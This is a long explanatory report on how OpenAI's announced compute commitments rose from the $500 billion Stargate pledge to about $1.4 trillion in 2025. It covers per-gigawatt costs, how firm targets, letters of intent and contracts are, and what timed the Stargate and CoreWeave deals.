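# How OpenAI's compute commitments grew from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2025, and what triggered each step

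## How compute commitments are counted, and what can trigger one

In January 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, joined the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX in announcing Stargate, a venture that was to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. By November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Between those announcements, OpenAI announced a series of deals with suppliers of chips, cloud services and money, some only days apart. New evidence about AI, customers, rivals or a shortage of cash may have driven those deals. Telling these causes apart requires comparing dates and knowing what the announced sums meant.

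### OpenAI at the end of 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders at first thought that ideas from top researchers mattered more than supercomputers (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 the company had changed its mind. It set up a for-profit arm and estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. At the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. OpenAI also sold subscriptions and charged developers for access to its models. Its newest line was the o-series, "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

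OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion and costs of $12.48 billion in 2024, according to audited accounts that Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, obtained and the Financial Times verified. That left an operating loss of $8.78 billion. Research and development accounted for $7.81 billion of the costs, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. News reports, including Quartz (2026), often give a net loss of $5.09 billion, but that figure leaves out $3.74 billion of losses that the accounts assign to other holders of the company's capital. The operating loss is the better guide to how much outside money OpenAI needed.

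OpenAI's largest cost was computing power from Microsoft, its biggest investor, as Fortune (2024) reported from documents the New York Times had seen. Microsoft was also the exclusive provider of new cloud capacity to OpenAI until January 2025, GeekWire noted. On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft (2025) gave up that exclusivity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could take new business elsewhere if Microsoft declined it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI building extra capacity, mainly for research and training. These changes made it much easier for OpenAI to sign with other suppliers, but they don't explain why it wanted so much computing power from them.

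### What a gigawatt is and what it costs

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company had about 0.6 gigawatts of compute in 2024, measured by the electricity its computers draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the average electricity use of Seattle.

Compute commitments are counted in units of power mostly because electricity is what runs short. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, treats power as a data center's most important metric because it largely determines where companies can build. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* also says available power is often the binding constraint on new capacity. Measuring power lets a company add up capacity across chips from different makers, which a simple chip count can't do sensibly. A site's power limit also stays the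 same when its owner replaces old chips with new ones.

The gigawatt has two weaknesses as a unit of compute. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a gigawatt installed in 2028 will provide more computing than one installed in 2024, and growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing. The figure also depends on whether it covers only the servers or the whole site. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that cooling and power delivery add about 14 percent to what the servers use, so one gigawatt of servers needs about 1.14 gigawatts for the whole site.

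OpenAI's executives put the cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt site costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia (NVIDIA's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Nvidia's share covers the graphics processors, or GPUs, that do most of the AI work, along with other processors and the networking that connects hundreds of thousands of chips.

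The rest pays for the building and the equipment that powers and cools it. That equipment is expensive because AI servers sit close together. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, and needs liquid cooling. According to the brokerage Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), GPUs account for 39 percent of the total cost and networking for 13 percent. Mechanical and electrical systems, including generators, transformers, backup power supplies and cooling, account for close to a third.

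But Bernstein's total was only $35 billion per gigawatt. Its analyst, Stacy Rasgon, thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips, and later estimates support this. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and Amelia Michael estimated $38 billion for the Nvidia systems on sale in 2025. The manufacturer Foxconn put the next generation, Vera Rubin, at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. So $50 billion looks high for what OpenAI could install in 2025 but about right for what it planned to install later.

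The assumed cost per gigawatt affects the headline totals. In September 2025, OpenAI announced 17 gigawatts of projects within 48 hours. Newsio's *Sam Altman on OpenAI's $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025) shows that the widely quoted total of $850 billion came from multiplying those 17 gigawatts by $50 billion, a price no supplier had quoted. For the 30 gigawatts behind Altman's November total, the gap between Bernstein's figure and OpenAI's comes to $450 billion, nearly as much as the $500 billion planned for Stargate.

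### Building cost and cost of ownership

The figures above are capital costs: what someone pays to put the site up and fill it with chips. Total cost of ownership is the cost of buying and running the equipment over its life. To get from one to the other, an analyst turns the purchase price into a yearly charge with the formula

annual charge = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly cost of borrowing or raising money and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. Chips wear out or fall behind sooner than buildings do, so they carry a higher charge. In Epoch AI's model every $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year, and every $1 billion of building costs $130 million.

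On these assumptions, a gigawatt site that costs $38 billion up front has a total cost of ownership of about $8.5 billion a year, of which only $0.9 billion is running cost. Although power is scarce, electricity is a small part of the total, at $1.3 billion a year even at Bernstein's higher price. The total depends most on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. In 2025 nobody knew which lifespan was closer to the truth for chips running AI around the clock.

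Five years at $8.5 billion a year comes to $42.5 billion, which is close enough to the building cost for people to confuse the two. Accounts of Altman's remarks differ on which one he meant. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* reports that he said in October 2025 that a gigawatt cost over $40 billion "to build". But Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* quotes him as saying "over that five-year lifecycle of that equipment" when he spoke of getting the cost down to about $20 billion.

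The distinction matters more for OpenAI than for a company that owns its data centers, because OpenAI mostly rents. Friar described the policy as "partnering rather than owning", and in 2026 the company still had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). A partner such as Oracle pays the capital cost, and OpenAI then pays rent for years. That rent has to cover the partner's capital and running costs, plus any profit. News reports can therefore give both a construction budget and a rental bill for the same gigawatt, and adding the two counts it twice.

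### Targets, letters of intent and contracts

In this report, a commitment is any publicly stated amount of compute or spending. Some of these promises are much firmer than others.

The weakest kind of commitment is a target, which states an intention but binds no one to pay. The Stargate pledge of January 2025 to invest up to $500 billion over four years is a target. In August 2025 Altman told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers in the "not very distant future", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Expects to Spend 'Trillions' on Infrastructure* (2025). That statement is too vague to count even as a target, because it gives no specific amount or date.

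A letter of intent is firmer. Two parties sign a statement that they plan a deal, but they have yet to agree on binding terms. Some letters lead to binding agreements, and others lapse. In a September 2025 letter with OpenAI, Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, its customer.

Under a contract, OpenAI must pay for compute as the supplier delivers it. The clearest case is from October 2025, when OpenAI said it "has contracted to purchase an incremental $250B" of services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

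Press coverage often did not distinguish among the three. The Decoder reported in a headline that OpenAI had signed $1 trillion of "contracts", though the sum included the Nvidia letter. How firm a contract is also depends on its terms and on the customer's ability to pay. Friar wrote that OpenAI builds flexibility into its contracts and commits capital in stages, as demand appears. Outsiders could not check how much flexibility, since few of the terms were public and OpenAI's filing for a stock-market listing in 2026 was confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). The analyst Gil Luria told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". His point applies to contracts too, because a supplier whose customer cannot pay will usually have to renegotiate.

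### Four possible triggers

A trigger is an event or need that came before a commitment and plausibly caused its timing or size. The triggers worth testing are new evidence of what AI models can do, growth in revenue and users, a rival's move, and a need for money.

Evidence of capability can explain the timing of a commitment only if it is new. OpenAI's leaders had believed for years that more compute makes better models. Its president, Greg Brockman, recalled that as early as 2017 the company's projections pointed to perhaps $10 billion of hardware, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. That belief can explain why OpenAI always wanted more compute, but not why it signed in one month rather than another. If capability evidence was the trigger, a striking model or research result should come first, and plans should then grow by an amount that the result helps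 to explain. A disappointing model should slow the deals down. The o-series is a natural candidate because those models improve when they get more compute while answering. Huang, who sells the chips, told investors that reasoning systems could need 100 or 1,000 times the computation of a one-shot reply, and the direction of that effect is not in dispute.

If customer demand drove a commitment, there should be signs of shortage before it, such as usage limits, delayed products or sales above forecast. The deal should also add capacity soon, since a site that opens in 2028 does not help users waiting in 2025. Friar showed that OpenAI's revenue and compute both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Demand could have led OpenAI to add compute, or the added compute could have made the sales possible. The correlation fits both explanations equally well, so it alone does little to show which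 is right.

It is hard to prove that rivalry triggered a particular commitment, because Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI announced new data centers so often in 2025 that some rival's move preceded almost anything OpenAI did. Better evidence would be a quick response that matched or exceeded the rival's figure, or internal discussion that named the race as the reason. There is some internal discussion of this kind. In September 2025, Altman wrote to staff, "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies," in a message that The Information obtained.

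A funding round that follows a deal is weak evidence that financing triggered it, because every large commitment creates a need for funds. Stronger evidence would be a supplier providing the cash, or a deal sized to the financing on offer rather than to a forecast of need. Nvidia's planned investment seems to fit this pattern, since OpenAI could spend the money on Nvidia chips. So does OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker AMD, which gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 10 percent of AMD's shares at a cent apiece. Altman had said in August that OpenAI was working on a new kind of financial instrument to pay for compute.

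### Dating a trigger

The events just before each announcement don't reliably show what triggered the commitment, for three reasons.

Talks begin months before an announcement. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024, four months before Stargate was announced, OpenAI was already asking the US government to help it build five-gigawatt data centers. An event in December could not have caused that plan, though it may have enlarged or accelerated it. The relevant date is therefore that of the earliest report of negotiations. Where no such report exists, the case for any recent trigger is weaker.

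People inside OpenAI also see models before the public does, so a release date is only the latest date by which they knew what a model could do. Suppose staff test a model in May, the company signs a contract in June and the model comes out in August. Going by the release date, the model came too late to influence the contract, but it may have been the reason for it. Relying on release dates therefore makes capability evidence look less important than it was.

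Several triggers can be present at once. In a post on December 27, 2024, less than four weeks before Stargate, OpenAI mentioned four: its 300 million users, its new reasoning models, the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI, and its need "to raise more capital than we'd imagined". Friar later described them as links in a loop, in which compute yields better models, better models bring in users, and revenue pays for more compute. If that is right, a single announcement will rarely show which trigger led to it. Comparing announcements is more useful, because some of these pressures were steady and others came and went. For instance, ChatGPT's audience grew all year, so that growth does not by itself explain why OpenAI announced 17 gigawatts in two days in September.

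## January 2025: the $500 billion Stargate pledge

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House. Altman, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle chairman Larry Ellison stood with him. OpenAI measured its progress against the $500 billion figure for the rest of the year. But the figure was a soft target, because at the time of the announcement the partners had yet to agree on terms, find most of the money or choose more than one site.

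### What the partners announced

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centers for OpenAI and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately." SoftBank would handle the finances and OpenAI the operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. Oracle and Nvidia would work with OpenAI to build and run the computers. Construction had started in Texas, and the partners were looking for more sites. They had not yet signed the final agreements on how to divide the cost.

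The next day, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion and that OpenAI would own 40 percent of the venture, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center*, which relays a report by The Information. Oracle and MGX would add $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics, leaving $55 billion of the first $100 billion to raise. In other accounts, Oracle and MGX would put in $7 billion each, which would leave $48 billion. The 40 percent stake doesn't show which figure is right, because $19 billion is 42 percent of the equity in the first version and 37 percent in the second. Either way, about half of the first stage had to come from lenders and new investors. SoftBank was responsible for raising the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

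Even the $19 billion shares were not fully settled. Three weeks later, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told analysts that the partners were still discussing how to split the equity. When one analyst asked whether SoftBank regarded the $500 billion as nearly a commitment, Goto replied, "The $500 billion is a plan," and allowed that the partners might fall short of it, according to SoftBank's *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025).

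The first $100 billion reportedly included projects already under way, such as the Texas site (S&P Global, *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure*, 2025).

OpenAI gave no power figure in its announcement. In a September statement on SoftBank's website, the partners described the January pledge as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment", which works out at OpenAI's usual $50 billion per gigawatt. Nover's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* reported that Morgan Stanley had estimated in January that Stargate would need 15 gigawatts. That implies about $33 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's estimate. The same pledge could therefore buy 50% more capacity at Morgan Stanley's implied cost than at OpenAI's.

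### A plan that Microsoft declined to fund

OpenAI had been using the name Stargate since 2023. After ChatGPT's early success, OpenAI and Microsoft planned a series of increasingly large supercomputers. The largest would hold millions of AI chips and cost about $100 billion. Microsoft's staff called it Mercury, and OpenAI's called it Stargate, after the 1994 film. *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, by the technology blogger Siegler, quotes these details from reporting by The Information.

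The Information first reported a $100 billion plan for Stargate in March 2024. According to DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project*, Stargate was to be the last of five phases and open in 2028, with Microsoft likely to pay. Maginative's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plan $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* adds that it might draw up to 5 gigawatts by 2030. If those rough cost and power figures describe the same project, the 2024 plan assumed about $20 billion per gigawatt. The January 2025 pledge would then be five times the cost of the older plan for only twice the power, so much of the apparent increase in ambition may reflect a higher assumed cost per gigawatt.

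Microsoft never funded the $100 billion Stargate project. Altman was negotiating it with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman. He returned five days later, but Nadella had become alarmed and decided against funding it. This account comes from New York Times passages reproduced in Siegler's *The $500B Phone Call*. It is a little hard to reconcile with The Information, which described the project as live four months after Nadella supposedly dropped it. Perhaps engineers kept planning while executives disagreed about the cost. The Information also reported a financial reason for caution, as Microsoft's managers were debating whether spending on this scale made sense.

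OpenAI got its first site, in Abilene, Texas, because Elon Musk decided not to use it. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, had been talking to Oracle and a small developer, Crusoe, about a data center there for xAI, but he decided to build one himself. In June 2024, Oracle and Crusoe began developing the site for OpenAI instead. Siegler puts that project at about $10 billion and writes that Altman wanted to turn it into the $100 billion Stargate.

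The Washington Post reported three days after the White House event that OpenAI and its partners had worked on the deal for months before Trump won the election. That fits the other dates, since Oracle was developing Abilene by June and OpenAI had taken its plans for five-gigawatt sites to the US government by September.

### Microsoft's right of first refusal

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In June 2024, the companies worked around this by running OpenAI's work on Microsoft's Azure cloud inside Oracle's data centers (Fortune, 2025). Stargate needed a new agreement because OpenAI was a lead owner and Oracle a direct partner, so Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal.

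Microsoft gave up little else. Under a contract that ran until 2030, it kept the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. It also kept its revenue-sharing deal and remained the only cloud provider through which developers could buy access to OpenAI's models. This probably suited Microsoft, since other companies would now pay for OpenAI's most expensive sites while Microsoft still received a share of its sales.

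Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had also made a "new, large Azure commitment", but neither company disclosed the amount. That spending was apparently separate from Stargate. If so, OpenAI's total commitments were already above $500 billion in January.

### The o3 results and Altman's statement on AGI

On December 20, 2024, a month before the White House event, OpenAI previewed o3, its second major reasoning model. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, o3 scored 76 percent within the test's spending limit and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, had scored about 5 percent. OpenAI also reported that o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which no earlier model had scored above 2 percent.

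These results gave OpenAI a good reason to want more chips, because o3's last 12 points on ARC-AGI had required so much computing. Offering such answers to hundreds of millions of people would take far more or far cheaper capacity.

But o3 can't have started Stargate. OpenAI's staff certainly saw the model's results before December 20, and they had worked with its predecessor, o1, for longer. But even the o1 preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, came three months after work began on Abilene for OpenAI, and the $100 billion goal dates from 2023.

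The o3 model might have influenced the step from $100 billion to $500 billion. *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, a New York Times article by Kang and Metz, reports that Altman told Trump about a $100 billion deal to build data centers on a phone call days before the inauguration. If the partners added the other $400 billion in the final weeks, they did so after OpenAI had seen o3. The evidence for this is thin. Altman may have been describing the first stage of a larger plan, and he was speaking to a president who, as Kang and Metz put it, loves a big deal. OpenAI's announcement also included no forecast of need from which anyone could derive $500 billion.

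In early January, about two weeks before the pledge, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". The post came much too close to the pledge to have caused it. It is also weak evidence of capability, because Altman was stating his own confidence while trying to raise a huge sum.

Altman's belief that AGI was near played a part in the deal. On the call with Trump, he said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term. At the White House, Son said that AGI "is coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow, according to Just Security. Son's opinion matters more than most because SoftBank was supposed to raise the money. Both men already held this view before January, so it does more to explain why they wanted a project on this scale than why they announced it when they did.

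### Short supply, SoftBank's money and a new president

A shortage of computing power fits the dates better. In October 2024, Altman told Reddit users that a lack of processing power had delayed OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. By the end of the year, he "wasn't getting enough server capacity from Microsoft" to stay ahead of rivals, The Information reported. One rival, Musk's xAI, had built a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in only 122 days and announced it in September.

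The shortage explains why OpenAI wanted Abilene, which was due to open around mid-2025. It explains much less of the $500 billion, most of which was for sites that the partners hadn't yet chosen and that could not relieve a shortage in 2024 or 2025.

Rivals' budgets may have influenced the size of the pledge. Stargate averaged $125 billion a year, which would have put OpenAI ahead of both Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon's cloud business had spent $75 billion on all its capital projects in 2024, by S&P Global's figures. But OpenAI had discussed a $100 billion project long before either company published those numbers, and in February 2024 Altman was in talks about raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production.

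Money had been the main obstacle since Microsoft backed out. OpenAI struggled to find the $100 billion until Altman won over SoftBank and MGX. Son had promised Trump in December that he would invest $100 billion in the United States over four years, and Axios reported that Stargate was part of that promise. The amount matches Stargate's first stage exactly, but this proves little because everyone involved kept using that round number, which was also the price of the supercomputer planned in 2023. The order of events is better evidence that money was the obstacle, since the plan stalled when Microsoft withdrew and resumed when SoftBank and MGX stepped in.

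Kang and Metz report that Altman and his partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office. OpenAI had been preparing since the spring of 2024. That June, its executives showed Trump an unreleased video generator in a Las Vegas hotel and argued that the country needed more data centers to beat China, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Musk was also suing OpenAI while advising Trump, so appearing at the White House offered Altman some protection.

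It is less clear whether the change of government made Stargate possible. The venture used no federal money, according to *What to Know About 'Stargate,' OpenAI's New Venture Announced by President Trump* (Perrigo, 2025). Washington also supported data centers under President Joe Biden, who ordered the leasing of federal land for gigawatt-scale sites a week before leaving office. Foreign money is the more plausible link. Siegler writes that the partners waited because Biden's officials were uneasy about foreign investment on such a scale, and both SoftBank and MGX are foreign. The Journal reported that Biden's limits on chip exports had also frustrated Altman's attempts to attract investors from the Middle East. A friendlier administration may therefore have brought the funding closer, but OpenAI had already wanted the data centers for more than a year.

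### DeepSeek's cheap model

On January 20, the day before the pledge, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled o1 on several tests at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's underlying model had cost less than $6 million. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors questioned whether AI needed so many chips. Nover wrote that DeepSeek's account, if true, could invalidate Stargate's entire premise.

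DeepSeek's R1 came too late to affect the announcement. Altman had described the deal to Trump the previous Friday, and the partners were in Washington for the inauguration. It is harder to explain why they kept the $500 billion figure afterwards.

R1 was weaker evidence against large data centers than the market's reaction suggested. DeepSeek's cost figure covered one training run and left out chip purchases, staff and earlier experiments. As a reasoning model, R1 also needed a lot of computing for each answer. OpenAI could use DeepSeek's methods with far more chips, and if a lower price per answer leads people to ask for many more answers, total demand for computing rises. Altman praised R1 but wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before".

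He would have had reason to write that even if he had doubts. When an analyst asked about DeepSeek on February 12, SoftBank's Goto said that as a non-engineer he found it hard to comment, and that SoftBank remained committed to AI. The partners could keep the $500 billion figure because it was only a target, and they could decide later, site by site, how much to build. If they had derived it from a careful estimate of computing needs, they would have had to redo some of the calculations.

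### Musk's charge and the slow start

Musk, who learned the details from television, attacked Stargate within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote, adding that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited him to visit the first site. When an interviewer asked Nadella about the claim, he answered only for Microsoft, saying "I am good for my $80 billion," according to NDTV's *"Satya Definitely Does Have Money," Says Elon Musk, Nadella Responds*.

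Musk was a competitor with a grudge, but he was right that nobody had the $500 billion. About half of the first $100 billion had no identified source. OpenAI was losing money, and the $19 billion it promised was nearly as much as it had ever raised, which Data Center Dynamics put at about $20 billion.

Musk's claim was less convincing about SoftBank, if he meant that it couldn't pay its own share. In February the company had about ¥5 trillion (roughly $33 billion) in cash, and Goto said it had ample room to borrow against its investments. But it also had other uses for that cash, including a planned investment in OpenAI.

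The partners planned to cover only part of the cost themselves and raise the rest through project finance, in which each data center has its own company and its own loans. Goto told analysts that the financing would include senior loans, which the project repays first, then riskier loans that pay more interest, and possibly preferred shares. SoftBank (2025) told shareholders in its annual report that its contribution would be "limited relative to the total project scale".

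Lenders to such a project usually want proof that a tenant will pay rent for years. In February an analyst asked Goto whether OpenAI would sign such a guarantee, and he said it was too early to discuss. Without one, lenders had only the building and its chips as security. Even a signed guarantee would have left them relying on a company that lost money every year.

On May 12, Bloomberg reported that risks from Trump's tariffs had slowed the financing talks, according to PYMNTS's *SoftBank's Stargate AI Investment Could Be Grounded by Tariff Worries*. Bloomberg also mentioned volatile markets and doubts about how much AI hardware was worth, according to The Edge Singapore. Cheap models like DeepSeek's R1 may have fed those doubts, in which case R1 did more to slow the lenders than to change the partners' minds.

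By July the venture had not completed any data-center deals. Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the venture had cut its goal for the year to one small site, probably in Ohio. TechRadar's *Open AI's massive Project Stargate is already struggling, may be scaled back* paraphrased Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, as saying that Stargate was "not even formed yet".

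SoftBank first conceded the delay on August 7, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025). Goto explained in SoftBank's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) that choosing sites was taking a long time, that the many parties still had matters to discuss, and that SoftBank and OpenAI each had a list of candidate sites and had to agree on which came first. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, later described a fight over control in which OpenAI at first wanted to own the data centers itself.

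SoftBank's accounts show that between April and June it invested ¥96.3 billion, roughly $650 million, in a category that Goto said was mainly Stargate. That is about 3 percent of the $19 billion Altman had mentioned in January, and Goto called the amount relatively small.

OpenAI went ahead without waiting for SoftBank, leading the work at Abilene and announcing a much larger expansion with Oracle alone in July. Goto told one analyst that SoftBank saw such deals as distinct from Stargate, then told another later on the same call that SoftBank had not yet decided whether they counted. But OpenAI counted the Oracle capacity toward Stargate, and by September, when it announced five more sites, it was using the name for nearly all its data-center projects. The $500 billion pledge survived the delays largely because OpenAI changed which projects counted toward it.

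In February 2025, Goto said only that SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds power plants, might help supply Stargate. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The campus has the same capacity as the January pledge, which OpenAI has described as 10 gigawatts.

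## March to September 2025: the CoreWeave rentals and the SoftBank round

While the Stargate partners were still choosing sites, OpenAI rented more computing power from CoreWeave, an American company that leases Nvidia chips in its data centers to AI developers. They signed contracts in March, May and September 2025, together worth up to $22.4 billion. That is less than 2 percent of the $1.4 trillion Altman cited in November, but these contracts were binding, unlike the $500 billion pledge in January. They are also the best test of whether OpenAI was buying compute because it couldn't serve its existing users.

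### What OpenAI signed

The March contract was the largest. OpenAI committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to the *Prospectus* CoreWeave issued that month for its initial public offering. OpenAI pays the full amount only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available, and either side can end the agreement for cause.

Spread evenly, the price comes to about $2.1 billion a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, that would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt, or somewhat less after CoreWeave's profit. OpenAI had about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024, so this was a large addition at the time, though very small compared with the 10 gigawatts planned for Stargate.

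CoreWeave still had to finance the equipment, so it set up a separate company to hold it and planned for that company to borrow the money. The lenders would have a signed promise of payment from OpenAI. In February, SoftBank's Goto had said it was too early to discuss such a promise for Stargate.

OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave stock and paid no cash for it. At the offering price of $40, that came to 8.75 million shares, just under 2 percent of the company. CoreWeave put its future revenue from the contract at up to $11.55 billion, which is $350 million less than the $11.9 billion headline figure, so the shares amounted to a discount of about 3 percent.

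The exact timing of the March agreement may owe more to CoreWeave's stock offering than to anything that happened at OpenAI that month. Microsoft had provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, a dependence that could worry new investors. With OpenAI's contract, CoreWeave could tell them that Microsoft would make up less than half of its future contracted revenue. A CoreWeave loan document on the filings site Boardroom Alpha dates the agreement to March 7, and CoreWeave issued its final prospectus on March 27. OpenAI would get CoreWeave shares only if the offering went ahead.

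On May 14, CoreWeave told analysts about a $4 billion expansion with an AI company it didn't name. A filing the next day identified the customer as OpenAI (Ludlow, 2025, *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*). That contract runs through April 2029 (Sophia, 2025, *Coreweave signs new $4 billion deal with OpenAI, filing shows*). On September 25, the same week OpenAI announced 17 gigawatts of other projects, CoreWeave (2025) announced a further contract for up to $6.5 billion.

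### Out of chips in February

On February 27, eight days before the March contract, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, but only to customers paying $200 a month. Altman wrote that the company had "been growing a lot" and was "out of GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025). Subscribers on the $20 plan had to wait for tens of thousands more chips, which he expected the following week.

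If customer demand drove the commitment, a shortage like this should come before it. But eight days is very little time to negotiate a contract worth three times OpenAI's revenue for the previous year, and the chips due the following week must have come from an earlier order. The longer shortage that Altman had been complaining about since at least October 2024 is a more likely cause.

That shortage came partly from growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, from 300 million in December 2024 to 400 million in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was also extremely expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens (fragments of words), 30 times the price for GPT-4o. If prices roughly follow computing costs, releasing GPT-4.5 made the shortage considerably worse.

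GPT-4.5 also weakens the case that new evidence of capability triggered the contract. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", and Axios' *OpenAI wins fresh funding — and momentum* (2025) mentioned earlier disappointment over delays to OpenAI's next big GPT upgrade. If OpenAI was buying compute on the strength of its latest model, it had some reason to hesitate, but it signed anyway. Its executives may have been thinking of the reasoning models, which had improved much faster, but neither OpenAI nor CoreWeave cited a research result. When CoreWeave (2025) announced the deal, Altman gave a reason that could apply to almost any purchase of computing power, saying it would help OpenAI "train even more powerful models and offer great services to even more users".

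### A million users in an hour

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 18 days after the CoreWeave agreement. Millions of people wanted pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, and OpenAI didn't have enough chips to make them. "Our GPUs are melting," Altman wrote, as TechSpot (2025) reported. On March 31, he said ChatGPT had added a million users in the previous hour. ChatGPT had taken five days to add that many after its launch in 2022.

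OpenAI temporarily limited use of the tool and delayed giving it to free users. Altman later said the company had also slowed the release of other features and borrowed computing power from its researchers, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*.

*New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) puts OpenAI's weekly users at 500 million, up 100 million since February. The image generator had been out for less than a week by then, so some of that growth probably came before its release. In mid-April, Fortune (2025) reported Altman's claims that the user base had doubled in a few weeks and that about 10 percent of the world used OpenAI's systems, which would be around 800 million people. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for confirmation, so 500 million is the safer figure for that spring.

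The March contract can't have been a response to this surge. OpenAI's staff knew that the image generator was coming and could have ordered capacity for it in advance, but they probably didn't expect this much demand, since they had to take chips away from researchers. CoreWeave also still had to finance the equipment in mid-March, so it couldn't have helped much two weeks later.

Of the CoreWeave deals, the May contract looks most like a response to the surge in users. CoreWeave disclosed it seven weeks after the image generator came out, when OpenAI already knew how short of chips it was. The March agreement allowed for further orders, so the companies could expand it fairly quickly. The dates are the only evidence, however, since neither company publicly tied the expansion to image generation. The May contract was also the smallest of the deals, at $4 billion over four years. That is about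 $1 billion a year, half the yearly rate of the March contract.

By September the stated purpose had changed. CoreWeave said the $6.5 billion contract would power the training of OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models". That makes a shortage of chips for existing users a less likely reason for the contract, but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI could move chips between training and serving customers, as it had in March. Extra training capacity would let it keep more of its other chips working for ChatGPT.

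OpenAI was apparently still short of capacity in August. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, its newest release, but "just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". He was preparing his audience for trillions of dollars of spending, so he had good reason to stress the shortage. The usage limits in March are better evidence, because they inconvenienced customers just as OpenAI was winning them.

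### Renting from Google

OpenAI also turned to Google, its strongest competitor in AI models, for cloud computing. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the companies had completed an agreement in May after months of talks, and that OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft had blocked a deal until January. In July, OpenAI listed Google among the suppliers that help run ChatGPT.

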